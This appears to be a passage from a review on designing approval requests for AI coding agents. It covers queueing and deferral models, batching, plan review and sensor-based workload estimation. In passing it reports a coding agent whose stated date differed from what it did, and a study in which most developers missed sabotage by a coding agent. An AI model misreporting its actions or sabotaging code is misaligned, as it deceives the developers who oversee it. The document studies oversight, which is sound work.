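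They prove that a simple rule handles the highest possible rate of incoming tasks without the queue growing forever. The system releases the next task only if the operator is idle and x is below a threshold. She sometimes rests while tasks are waiting, but completes more tasks as a result. When single tasks are short compared with τ, x is close to the share of time she spends working, and the number of tasks she completes per minute is roughly x divided by the time each one takes. The table uses invented figures.

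| Share of time spent on requests | Minutes per request | Requests answered per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 15 |
| 70% | 2 | 21 |
| 100% | 4 | 15 |

The proof assumes identical tasks that arrive at regular intervals. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes a later model in which the operator's speed keeps changing while she works on a task. The best policy in that model is also a threshold on recent utilisation.

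These models measure only how many tasks the operator completes. That is a poor goal for approval requests, because a reviewer can complete more of them by not reading them. If overload makes the developer approve in two seconds what used to take two minutes, her measured performance improves and the model assigns her more work. To use a threshold safely, a designer would have to set it by the detection rate, but no measured curve relates a reviewer's detection rate to how busy she has recently been.

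Savla and Frazzoli's rule never drops a task, but *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) allows the operator to leave some undone. In one example, she has 30 seconds for ten tasks, and the expected reward for spending t seconds on a task is 1/(1 + e^(5 − t)). This curve is S-shaped, so she earns almost nothing from a brief glance. The best plan is to drop six tasks and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four, for a total reward of about 3.7. If she divided her time equally among all ten, she would earn about 1.2.

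The example applies well to a reviewer with a pile of requests, because a glance at the command to delete "bookings_old" won't reveal the invoicing job. But a dropped request, like an unanswered one, must never count as approval. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) describes a less drastic alternative, in which software recommends how thoroughly the operator should handle each task, given her cognitive state. The software might then recommend a quick look at a request to run the tests and a full check of a deletion.

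### Choosing cases and reviewers

The queue models treat all tasks as alike. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, accounts for how tasks differ. A system learns from past cases whether a model or a person is more likely to decide a new case correctly, and sends the case to that one. Most such systems assume that the person is equally accurate all day.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FALCON, bases each decision on the case itself and on how many cases the person has handled in the session. The simulated person first warms up and then tires. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at about 100%, and then declines towards 70% along an S-shaped curve. Sending a case to the person now makes her slightly less accurate later, so the system has to plan ahead.

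The designer also sets a range for the share of cases that go to the person. Training penalizes the system when the share falls outside that range, and the penalty grows until the share returns to it. This keeps the system from exhausting the person with requests or rarely consulting her.

FALCON beat the best of four earlier methods by 0.9 to 3 points on four sets of images, including photographs and slides of colon tissue. The score, out of 100, summarises accuracy across different shares of human decisions. In a further test with simulated people it had not trained on, its lead was about 2.5 points when they stayed accurate and more than 4 when they tired. One test simulated radiologists using a published curve in which recall on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The simulation assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers before the next session.

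FALCON maximises accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. If 1% of proposed actions are harmful, a system that approves everything is 99% accurate. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with DeCCaF, a system developed at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. DeCCaF gives each kind of error its own weight. In the main test, accepting a fraudulent bank application counted about 18 times as much as rejecting a legitimate one.

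DeCCaF also distributes cases among several people, each with a fixed limit on how many they can take per batch, such as a day's cases. It estimates how likely each person is to be right about each case, then searches for the best assignment of the whole batch. The limits matter because one person may be the best reviewer for every case. Suppose the developer would judge the deletion correctly 80% of the time and a change to a settings file 70% of the time, while her colleague would manage 55% and 65%. The developer is better at both, but each has time for only one. Giving her the deletion and her colleague the settings change yields 1.45 correct decisions on average, and the reverse yields 1.25.

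In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. A company can train it with just one analyst's decision on each past case, which is usually the only decision it has, but it also needs to know which decisions were right. Fraud is often discovered eventually, but when a reviewer refuses to let an AI delete something, nobody may ever find out whether the deletion would have done harm.

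In DeCCaF, analysts stay equally accurate up to their limit, whereas in FALCON, the single reviewer gradually becomes less accurate. Neither system has been tested with people. The models in this section are also designed for quite different goals.

| Model | What it decides | What it optimises | What it assumes about the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | After which steps to ask for a check | Shortest expected user time | Finds every error she checks for |
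| *Oversight Has a Capacity* | How risky an action must be before the guard escalates it | Fewest dangerous actions that pass | Perfect up to a limit, then worse with each request |
| Savla and Frazzoli | When to release the next task | Highest rate of tasks without a growing queue | Speed depends on how busy she has been |
| Zhang and colleagues (FALCON) | Which cases go to a person | Accuracy within a range of human decisions | Warms up, then tires |
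| Alves and colleagues (DeCCaF) | Which person gets which case | Lowest cost of errors within fixed limits | Equally accurate up to her limit |

The models can therefore lead to different decisions about the same request. If the agent is 99% reliable, the checkpoint model would save time by leaving the deletion until the final check. DeCCaF might send it to the developer at once because a mistake would do so much damage. Savla and Frazzoli's rule would hold it if she had been busy for the past hour. The harm an error would do seems the best starting point for approval requests, since their purpose is to prevent harmful errors. Time and fatigue then limit how many requests the system can send.

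### Batching and grouping

A system can also reduce interruptions without dropping any requests, by collecting them and delivering several together. Suppose requests arrive at a rate of n per minute, each delivery costs the developer I in lost concentration, and each minute's delay to a request costs c. If the system delivers a batch every T minutes, a request waits T/2 on average, and the total cost per minute is

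I/T + cnT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2I/(cn)). With one request every ten minutes, an interruption that costs $5 and an idle agent that costs $2 a minute, the best interval is about seven minutes. Each batch would average less than one request, so batching gains nothing. If the agents have other work and a minute's delay costs ten cents, the best interval is about 32 minutes, with around three requests in each batch.

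The formula assumes that three requests sent together interrupt the developer no more than one does, and that she reviews each as well as she would alone. The second assumption is doubtful because, as with clinicians' reminders, she may start giving similar prompts the same answer. A button that approves the whole batch would make this worse, because she could miss one harmful command among nine harmless ones.

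Batches let the system put the riskiest requests first. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, full escalation lets 57% of the dangerous actions through. By the same formula, about 37% would get through if all 83 dangerous actions came before the harmless ones, a smaller share than at the best escalation rate. No guard can sort that well, but even a rough order would put more of the dangerous requests early, when the reviewer is most attentive.

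Grouping requests by context reduces a different burden, the time spent recalling what each agent was doing. If three agents each have two questions, and the developer needs two minutes to recall an agent's work, answering them in mixed order could take 12 minutes of recall. Taking each agent's questions together would halve that. The shorter confirmations in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggest that the amount of history a person must consider affects her effort. But their participants followed one agent at a time, and none of these models or experiments tests whether grouping helps people catch harmful actions.

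### Approving a plan

An agent can also describe its plan before it starts and ask the developer to approve it, which replaces many small questions with one larger one. Zhou and colleagues argue that early errors often come from poorly communicated goals, and that reviewing the plan could correct these before any work is done. They suggest using the estimated reliability of each step to choose which parts of the plan the user must review. Users of Claude Code do at least reject plans far more often than single commands.

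The study of failed runs by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of how much a plan review could catch. In 37 of the 95 runs, the fault began while the agents were setting the scope of the task or deciding what to do, and in 34 it began while they were carrying out an action. The agents made some of the decisions in the first group during the run, so a review at the start could have caught only some of those faults. The plan also matters for recovery. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, and in 56 the agent would have repeated the fault because the fault was in a plan or policy.

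An agent may not follow even a good plan. The most common error in Zhou and colleagues' first study was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, the agent listed 4 July as the date it had selected, but the screen showed 9 July. The plan itself can also hide a fault. The developer might reasonably approve a plan to "remove unused tables", which doesn't mention the invoicing job, and see the problem only when the agent names the table. Approving the plan can replace questions about routine steps, but the software should still request approval before the deletion, and request it again for the plan if the agent changes it.

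A request for approval could include any evidence that contradicts the agent's belief. Wang and colleagues found such evidence before the failure in 72% of the runs they examined, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. For the deletion, the evidence might be a line in an earlier log showing that the invoicing job read the table last month.

### Several agents and shared reviewers

Developers now often run several agents at once, so each person receives more requests. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 experienced users at their own research organisation, Microsoft. Eight typically ran three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. Participants mainly started extra sessions to fill time otherwise spent waiting. One who ran five or six reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Others missed requests for input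 or lost track of which session was doing what.

The developer's time limits how many agents she can run. If an agent works for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of her time, it takes up a fifth of her time. Three agents take up 60% and five take up all of it, leaving her no time for the payments fault. If her speed followed the invented figures in the queue example, a fourth agent would push her past the most productive level.

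The researchers built a tool that helps developers divide work among agents, logs each session, and shows on a dashboard which agents need an answer. Sixteen developers did matched coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tickets (small units of assigned work) at a 63% higher rate, handled an average of one more agent at their peak, and switched contexts less. Fourteen of the 16 preferred it to their usual setup.

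However, they did not report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. The tool helped them notice which agent was waiting, but they still had to go back to the code to judge its work. The higher output is weak evidence of better review, because developers can also finish more tickets by checking less. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Most of those failures involved minimal review of the code. Testing the dashboard with planted faults would show whether it helps developers detect faults or only work faster.

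Teams can also share reviewers, so a request goes to whoever is free. Suppose two developers each receive 12 requests an hour at random times and spend an average of three minutes on each, with wide variation. By standard queueing formulas, the average wait is about 4.5 minutes if each developer answers only her own requests, and 1.7 minutes if they share one queue.

The advantage disappears if unfamiliar requests take longer. Under sharing, about half the requests go to the developer who didn't start the task. If those take five minutes each, the average review time rises to four minutes and the wait to roughly seven, which is longer than with separate queues. That developer may also judge them less well, as in the assignment example. A team would therefore do better to send requests to the person who started the task whenever she is available.

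## Estimating workload and attention from gaze, body signals and behaviour

FALCON estimates how tired a reviewer is from the number of cases she has handled, but that number doesn't measure how demanding her work was. Sensors might measure this, and the fourth premise is that a system can use them to estimate the reviewer's state.

No sensor measures workload directly, so software has to infer it from signals such as pupil width, measured by a camera, or pulse, measured by a wristband. These signals tend to change when people think harder, but they all change for other reasons too. Charles and Nixon (2018), in *Measuring mental workload using physiological measures*, reviewed 58 articles and concluded that no single measure clearly distinguishes levels of workload.

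| Signal | Equipment | Usual change as workload rises | Time needed to detect it | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Infrared eye tracker | Wider | 0.5 to 2 seconds | Light, viewing distance, emotion, reward, age |
| Fixations and saccades | Eye tracker | Depends on the task | Several seconds | Screen layout, text, skill |
| Blinks | Webcam or eye tracker | Fewer in visual tasks | Half a minute or more | Dry air, contact lenses, sleepiness |
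| Heart rate | Chest electrodes or wristband | Faster | Several seconds | Movement, posture, caffeine, stress |
| Heart rate variability | Chest electrodes or a precise wristband | Usually lower | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | Breathing, age, fitness |
| Skin conductance | Electrodes on the fingers or wrist | Higher | 1 to 3 seconds | Heat, surprise, emotion |
| EEG | Electrodes on the scalp | More theta, less alpha | A few seconds | Muscle activity, eye movements, drowsiness |
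| Near-infrared imaging | Lights and detectors on the forehead | More oxygen-rich blood | About 5 seconds | Blood flow in the scalp, hair, movement |
| Keyboard, mouse and task logs | Software only | Depends on the task | Seconds to minutes | Typing habits, kind of work |

### Signals from the eyes

An eye tracker shines infrared light on the eyes and films them, often at 100 or more frames per second. Software then measures the width of each pupil and works out where the person is looking.

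According to Mathôt's *Pupillometry* (2018), the pupil narrows in bright light or when a person focuses on something close, and widens with arousal or mental effort. The widening with effort seems to involve brain systems that regulate alertness, including the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control* reports that this widening peaks half a second to two seconds after its cause.

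Harder tasks usually widen the pupil more, but only up to a point (van der Wel and van Steenbergen, 2018, *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks*). When people had to remember more digits than they could manage, the pupil stopped widening or began to narrow, and in one experiment its average size fell below the starting level. A developer who has lost track of the payments fault could therefore have the same pupil size as one with nothing to do.

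Van der Wel and van Steenbergen also consider whether the pupil reflects a task's difficulty or the effort a person puts into it, and favour effort. That would be useful here, since a reviewer who makes no effort will probably miss the invoicing job. But her pupils cannot show whether she is putting the effort into the request or the payments code.

Light is the main practical problem in measuring mental effort from pupil width. It can change the width by several millimetres, whereas mental effort seldom adds more than half a millimetre. The pupil starts to narrow as little as 0.18 seconds after a light comes on (*Eyeing up the Future of the Pupillary Light Reflex in Neurodiagnostics*), and it widens again when a developer switches from a white web page to a dark terminal window. Feelings also affect pupil width. *Cortical modulation of pupillary function* lists lying, enjoyment and dislike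 among the things that widen the pupil, and Cole, Lightman and colleagues (2022), in *Tonic and phasic effects of reward on the pupil*, found that people's pupils were wider when they were working for a larger reward.

Eye movements consist mainly of fixations, in which the eyes rest on one spot, and saccades, the rapid jumps between them. Both should change with workload, because people look longer at things that are hard to understand and search more when they can't find what they need. The direction of the change depends on the task, so an estimator has to take the task into account. *GazeMind* (2026), a study of smart glasses by researchers at Meta, Northwestern University and HarmonEyes, found that higher load meant longer fixations and proportionally fewer saccades during reading. In a card game, where players had to watch the cards and each other, higher load meant more saccades.

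People also suppress blinks when blinking might make them miss something. In *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load*, Charles and Nixon (2017) counted fewer blinks in visually demanding tasks, and fewer still when the load in those tasks was higher. An ordinary webcam is enough to count blinks, but a short recording can't show whether the rate has fallen, because someone who blinks 15 times a minute blinks only once every four seconds on average.

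### Heart and skin

Sympathetic nerves speed up the heart under stress or effort. Parasympathetic nerves slow it down, and their influence rises and falls with each breath, which makes the gaps between beats uneven. Mental effort tends to increase sympathetic activity and reduce parasympathetic activity, so the heart beats faster and more evenly.

Suppose four successive gaps between beats last 800, 840, 790 and 830 milliseconds. The average is 815, or about 74 beats a minute. A common measure of variability, called RMSSD, uses the differences between neighbouring gaps:

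√((40² + 50² + 40²) / 3) ≈ 44 milliseconds

Measuring differences this small requires precise timing. In *Signals of Success and Struggle*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a wristband that measures the pulse optically 64 times a second, or about every 16 milliseconds. They consider this sufficient for measuring heart rate but not for reliably measuring its short-term variability.

Variability also takes time to measure. Ten seconds may be enough, but the standard recording lasts five minutes. The average busy spell in the Microsoft logs lasted 43 seconds, so a five-minute recording could mix several busy spells with the free time between them.

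Heart rate also responds to physical activity, so *Human Mental Workload* warns researchers to keep physical load roughly constant when they use heart rate to measure mental workload. Otherwise, a developer who has just climbed the stairs would seem to be under high mental workload. A 2025 review of field studies, *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*, still recommends heart measures for workplaces, especially alongside a questionnaire, because they are fairly cheap and unobtrusive.

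A skin conductance sensor passes a tiny current between two electrodes. Sympathetic nerves activate the sweat glands, and moist skin conducts electricity better. *Sensitivity of the Spatial Distribution of Fixations* describes an experiment by Mehler and colleagues in which 121 people drove in a simulator while the difficulty varied. Their skin conductance, breathing rate and heart rate variability changed with the difficulty. However, sweat glands react to alarm as well as effort, so a message about a failed payment server could have the same effect on skin conductance as a difficult piece of code.

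### Brain activity and computer use

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the small voltages that appear on the scalp when large numbers of brain cells are active together. Software separates the signal into frequency bands. Theta waves, at about four to eight cycles a second, tend to strengthen as people hold more in memory, and alpha waves, at about eight to thirteen, tend to weaken as they process more information. EEG responds within milliseconds, but measuring the strength of a band reliably takes a few seconds. Clenching the jaw or moving the eyes can produce larger voltages than the brain does, and few developers would wear electrodes all day.

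Functional near-infrared spectroscopy estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. Near-infrared light passes through skin and bone, and blood absorbs different wavelengths depending on how much oxygen it carries. A brain region receives more oxygen-rich blood about five seconds after it becomes more active. Sensors on the forehead can detect this increase in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and working memory. The method is less affected than EEG by electrical noise from muscles, but changes in scalp blood flow can look like brain activity.

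Keyboard, mouse and task logs need no extra equipment and record typing, corrections, pauses, window switches and events such as test runs. Slow typing or frequent corrections may indicate a difficult problem, but no pattern has a fixed meaning. In the Codellaborator study, for example, students who stopped typing were often thinking hard. Logs are more useful for finding breakpoints than for judging difficulty, because software can record the end of a test run directly instead of inferring it from body signals.

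### Group differences and single moments

*A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (Tao, Tan and colleagues, 2019) covers 91 studies, with a median of just 16 participants. The studies reported 403 results on 78 measures, and 72% of the results were statistically significant. The share was 79% for pupil width, 71% for blink rate, 67% for heart rate, 75% for EEG theta and 59% for EEG alpha. It was highest for skin measures, at 86%, but few studies used them.

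These percentages don't show how often a measure is right about one person at one moment. Suppose the developer's pupil widths in easy and hard work form two bell curves of equal spread, with averages 0.8 standard deviations apart, which psychologists usually consider a large difference. If easy and hard moments are equally common, the best cut-off still classifies only about 66% of them correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

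The review by Tao and colleagues also contains contradictory findings on heart rate variability. As workload rose, one measure, SDNN, fell in most studies, but another, RMSSD, usually rose, even though both increase when the time between heartbeats becomes less even.

### From a raw trace to "high workload"

Pupil size can illustrate how a system makes an estimate. Suppose an eye tracker records the developer's pupil 250 times a second for five seconds, giving 1,250 readings. She blinks once, and the tracker loses her pupil for 0.2 seconds, or 50 readings. The software fills this gap with a straight line between the readings on either side. It then removes very fast fluctuations, which are mostly noise. Cao and colleagues filtered out anything faster than four cycles a second. The cleaned readings average 3.67 millimetres.

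On its own, this number means little because some people have wider pupils than others. The software therefore needs a personal baseline. If the developer's pupils averaged 3.40 millimetres during an earlier quiet period, with a standard deviation of 0.15, her score is

z = (3.67 − 3.40) / 0.15 = 1.8

This score is a feature, a number that summarises one aspect of the signal over a time window. Real systems use many features. Cao and colleagues computed 29 from the eyes in half-second windows and six from the heart in 15-second windows. Short windows capture sudden changes, but their values are less steady than those from longer windows.

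To turn the score into a category, the system needs examples with known labels. Suppose that other people scored 0.2 on average during easy work and 1.4 during hard work, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If easy and hard work are equally common, the best cut-off is halfway between the averages, at 0.8. The developer's 1.8 is above it, so the system outputs "high workload". The probability that she is doing hard work is

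1 / (1 + e^(−1.2 × (1.8 − 0.8))) ≈ 77%

Here 1.2 is the distance between the two averages. With these figures, the cut-off gives the right answer about 73% of the time.

The result also depends on how common hard work is. If it takes up only a fifth of the developer's day, the same reading means a 45% chance of hard work, and the system should output "low workload". Light can also distort the score. If a dark window widens her pupils by 0.3 millimetres, her score rises by two points, enough to move an average easy moment well past the cut-off.

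A model should be tested on people whose data was not used to train it. Neighbouring windows from the same person are very similar, so a model tested on randomly selected windows can do well by recognising people it was trained on. A common remedy is to train on everyone except one person, test on that person, and repeat this for each participant. Feature selection must also exclude the test person's data, because picking the features that work best across all participants lets the test data influence the model.

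### NASA-TLX and other labels

The training labels determine what a model classifies as "high workload". Researchers can base these labels on the difficulty of the task they set, the participant's own rating, or how well the participant performed.

The most common questionnaire in the studies that Tao and colleagues reviewed is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After a task, a person rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100. In the original version, she also compares the six in pairs and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times she chooses an aspect is its weight. The developer might give these answers after an hour on the payments fault:

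| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the task took | 80 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed she felt | 40 | 2 |
| Performance | How successful she was (higher means worse) | 50 | 3 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work | 70 | 4 |
| Frustration | How irritated or discouraged she felt | 60 | 1 |

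Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 15 gives a workload of about 65. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which here is 51. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), participants rated only mental demand, effort and frustration, because the experiment involved no physical exertion, time pressure or competition. The developer's average on those three scales would be 70. The same hour can therefore score above or below a cut-off for "high workload", depending on the version of the questionnaire.

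NASA-TLX also gives one score for a whole task, which people rate from memory, so it can't show that the developer was overloaded for two minutes and then waited three minutes for a test run. In *GazeMind*, participants said their current load aloud every 15 to 30 seconds. This gives finer labels, but answering that often is itself an interruption.

People's ratings of their own workload often don't match the difficulty of the task. Participants in *GazeMind* reported high load in only 45% of the trials that the researchers had designed to be hard. A model that reproduced those ratings perfectly would be marked wrong in the other 55% if it were judged by difficulty.

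### What trained models achieve

Accuracy figures are hard to compare without knowing how many categories a model chose from and what it would score by guessing. The *n*-back result below comes from an experiment by Hogervorst and colleagues that van der Wel and van Steenbergen describe. In an *n*-back task, people see a series of letters and say whether each matches the one *n* steps earlier.

| Source | Task | Categories | Guessing | Accuracy | People in the test |
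|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Wel and van Steenbergen | *n*-back memory task | High or low load | 50% | 75% from pupils, 80% from EEG | Not given in the review |
| *GazeMind* | Reading problems and a card game | Low, moderate or high self-rated load | 33% | 62.7% | 46 people not used for training |
| Cao and colleagues | Strategy video game | Later win or loss | 50% | 86% (balanced) | 35 people, each left out in turn |

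*GazeMind* collected data from 152 people wearing eye-tracking glasses and used 106 of them to build the system. It converts the last five seconds of eye movements into a table and gives it to GPT-4o, a large language model, instead of training a model on the numbers alone. The prompt also contains rules for the current task, a description of the wearer's usual eye behaviour, and three labelled examples from similar people in similar situations. A new user first completes a short listening task, which provides the personal baseline. The system responds in about two seconds, which is fast enough to decide whether to hold an approval request.

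Conventional models trained on the same data scored between 33% and 38% on new people, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 39.6% with the table alone, 49.1% when given the task rules and personal profile as well, and 62.7% with the labelled examples. A conventional model given the same extra information in numerical form reached only 45.4%, so the information does not explain all of GPT-4o's gain. The gap is surprisingly wide for two models with the same information, so the result needs confirmation from another team.

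The paper suggests that accuracy of around 60% may be close to the limit for these labels, because participants gave the same rating at the same difficulty only about 61% of the time. But some of that disagreement could reflect real differences in how hard people found the problems, which a good model should be able to detect. Even if the system is close to the limit, it is wrong more than a third of the time.

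Cao and colleagues had 35 people play *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which a series of easier fights leads to a much harder opponent. They tried to predict who would win at the end with a model that used eye and heart signals from the easier part. Nineteen people won and 16 lost. The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wins and the share of losses that the model identified. A model that always predicts a win scores 50% on this measure.

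Adding the heart signals to the eye signals raised the number of correct predictions from 29 to 30 of the 35 players. With so few players, the 95% confidence interval for the combined model's accuracy runs from about 71% to 94%. The researchers don't report repeating the feature selection with each test player left out, so the accuracy may also be somewhat too high.

Removing the features for where players looked cut the model's balanced accuracy from 83% to 40%, while removing pupil size made no difference. Players who went on to win spent more time looking at their potions, items they could use in a fight, so the model may have picked out people who had understood the game. Cao and colleagues did not compare the model with a simpler predictor, such as how much health a player had left before the final fight.

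### Predicting interruptibility

Another line of research predicts directly whether someone can be interrupted. In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), James Fogarty, Scott Hudson and colleagues asked office workers at random times how interruptible they were, then trained models on simple signals, such as whether anyone was talking and whether the worker was using the computer. The models estimated interruptibility about as well as human observers did. They worked without cameras or body sensors, but the researchers cautioned that they had sampled a narrow group of people.

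In *Interruptibility of Software Developers and its Prediction Using Psycho-Physiological Sensors* (2015), Manuela Züger and Thomas Fritz put body sensors on 20 developers, some in a laboratory and some at work, and could distinguish good from bad moments to interrupt them in both settings. A later two-week study of 13 developers by Züger and colleagues, *Sensing Interruptibility in the Office* (2018), compared body signals with computer activity. Computer activity predicted the developers' ratings of their own interruptibility with 74.8% accuracy, body signals with 68.3%, and the two together with 75.7%, so the body sensors added less than one percentage point. For a developer working at a desk, a designer could reasonably start with computer activity logs and add body sensors only if they improve the predictions.

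### Why each state needs its own label

A model trained to recognise workload may not recognise attention. Prajod and colleagues measured both in 34 people who read news articles with no notice about the use of AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. The one-line notice led to longer total fixation times and more saccades, which the researchers interpret as closer visual scrutiny. Pupil size and scores on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire did not differ significantly, so a model trained on those scores could have missed the change in how people read. However, participants always read the articles without a notice first, so practice may have affected the comparison, and 34 people are too few to rule out a small difference in workload.

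The same signal can indicate different states. Pupil width indicates workload in many experiments, but *Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting* uses it to study lapses of attention. Whether a model trained on pupil width learns to detect workload or lapses of attention depends only on its training labels.

Researchers could label the developer's attention to the deletion request by asking her afterwards which table the command would have deleted. To label fatigue, they need a record of her sleep or her reaction times on a simple test, because people who are short of sleep underestimate how impaired they are. They could label interruptibility by measuring her resumption lag or asking her whether this is a good moment. A label of success or failure, as in Cao and colleagues' experiment, reflects skill as well as several states. A model trained on such labels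 might identify code the developer doesn't know well, even when she is rested and has little else to do.

Because these states overlap, a workload estimate can still reveal something about interruptibility. Suppose half of the developer's moments involve high workload, and 70% of those are bad times to interrupt her, compared with 30% of the others. A perfect workload detector would then identify good and bad times correctly 70% of the time. One that is right about workload 73% of the time, like the pupil example, would manage only

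0.73 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.30 ≈ 59%

provided its errors have nothing to do with interruptibility. Predicting whether she would refuse a harmful deletion adds yet another step, and each imperfect link weakens the prediction further.

If the hard task always comes last, a model trained to estimate difficulty may also learn to recognise tiredness or the passage of time instead. A developer's hardest problem might come in the morning or the evening, and a model that had confused difficulty with fatigue would misjudge at least one of these cases. *GazeMind* reduced this risk by cycling through the difficulty levels about once a minute.

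## Whether the estimates track careful review

Suppose a system measures the developer's pupils, pulse and typing just before the agent asks to delete "bookings_old", and outputs "high workload". The output is reliable if the same state always gives the same reading. It is valid if it reflects workload or attention rather than something that often accompanies them, such as stress or the time of day. It is useful if it predicts the detection rate, which even a valid estimate may fail to do.

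### Readings that drift

A dark window can change the developer's pupil size as much as a hard problem does, and climbing stairs can have as large an effect on her pulse. Other influences build up slowly. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, list several that could alter EEG readings during a session: electrodes shift slightly, nervous participants relax as they get used to the laboratory, others grow drowsy or start to crave caffeine, and people with tired eyes may squint, which adds muscle activity to the recording. Schroeder and colleagues did not measure how much each contributes, but together these changes could make the same workload look different in the morning and the afternoon.

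Familiarity with the situation has a similar effect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment with programmers who wore a smartwatch, signs of physical arousal declined gradually over the session, whatever the task. If a system took its baseline during the developer's first morning with a wristband, she might appear relaxed for weeks afterwards because she had stopped noticing the wristband.

Sensors also work better on some people than on others. Cabrall and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested a car that took over when its driver looked away from the road. The eye tracker lost some drivers' eyes more often than others'. A system that treated missing data as inattention would keep misjudging the same people.

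Estepp and Christensen (2015), in *Electrode replacement does not affect classification accuracy in dual-session use*, replaced people's electrodes between two sessions and found that a workload classifier was as accurate as before. So putting a sensor back on need not make an estimate less accurate, even if other things change from day to day.

### New people, tasks and days

A steady reading can still measure the wrong thing. One way to check is to test the model on people it has never seen.

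The results are mostly modest and vary widely from person to person. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) used signals from wearable sensors to detect stress in 21 people, testing on each person in turn after training on the rest. Balanced accuracy averaged 70%, where guessing scores 50%, but ranged from 51% to 98% across individuals. A designer has no obvious way to know in advance where a given developer will fall in that range. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) ran the same kind of test on three sets of wearable data. Accuracy was 71% for stress and exercise, 63% for exam performance, and 50% for cognitive load, which is the closest of the three to what an approval system needs to measure.

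Workload estimates are often wrong even with better sensors. Khan, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification*, used near-infrared brain imaging on 38 people who drove in a simulator while doing a memory task at three levels of difficulty. Their best accuracy on new people was 56%. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) tested classifiers on each of 72 people after training on the others. Accuracy was 43% using facial movements and 51% using task performance. If the same is true of programming, the developer's test results could reveal more about her workload than her facial movements.

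*Reading Task Classification Using EEG and Eye-Tracking Data* (2021) is closer to measuring careful review because it tested whether models could distinguish different kinds of reading. For people not in the training data, median accuracy was between 52% and 57% from eye movements and between 49% and 54% from EEG, which is close to guessing. A model this inaccurate on new people is unlikely to detect that the developer is only skimming a request.

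Gallegos Ayala, Haslacher and colleagues (2023) report in *Assessment of mental workload across cognitive tasks using a passive brain-computer interface* that classifiers trained on one task do not generalise well to others, and that attempts to fix this have only partly succeeded. *Systematic Review of Experimental Paradigms and Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that about 58% of EEG workload studies built models to work across people, about 10% across sessions, and about 4% across tasks. Roy, Hinss and colleagues (2022) organised a competition on estimating workload from one session to the next, and their *Retrospective on the First Passive Brain-Computer Interface Competition on Cross-Session Workload Estimation* describes the variability of brain signals as a major challenge. The developer would need a model trained during Monday's payments fault to work during Thursday's database migration,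 which is both a new session and a new task.

Stress is especially hard to separate from workload. Bagheri and Power (2022), in *Simultaneous Classification of Both Mental Workload and Stress Level*, point out that the two often change together in real life, so a system designed to detect only one of them may be unreliable. Mühl, Jeunet and Lotte (2014), in *EEG-based workload estimation across affective contexts*, found some encouraging evidence. They had 24 people do easy and hard tasks in stressful and calm conditions, and models trained on a person in one condition could transfer to the other.

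Task difficulty can also be a poor label for workload. One dataset that Schroeder and colleagues analysed includes a 6-back version of the *n*-back memory task. This version is close to impossible, and the researchers suspect that some participants gave up, which would make it less taxing than the 3-back. A model trained on those labels would then learn to assign the highest workload to people who have stopped trying.

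### Test designs that inflate accuracy

Many published accuracies are much higher than these, often because the same people appear in both the training data and the test data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows the effect in a constructed example with 30 people, each with one label, positive or negative, and 20 short EEG-like recordings. When the recordings are split at random, the model can identify the person and repeat their label, and it gets 582 of the 600 recordings right, or 97%. When it is tested on people who were not in the training data, it gets 426 right, or 71%.

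The same thing happens with real data. *In-Ear SpO2 for Classification of Cognitive Workload* (2021) measured blood oxygen in the ears of eight people during memory tasks. With all participants' five-second recordings shuffled together, the model told four levels of difficulty apart with 94% accuracy. When tested on each person after training on the others, it was 67% accurate, even though it only had to tell the easiest level from the hardest. Its accuracy was 97% for one person and 34% for another, which is worse than guessing. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) reports very high EEG accuracy when training and validation data come from the same people, but chance-level accuracy on people left out of training.

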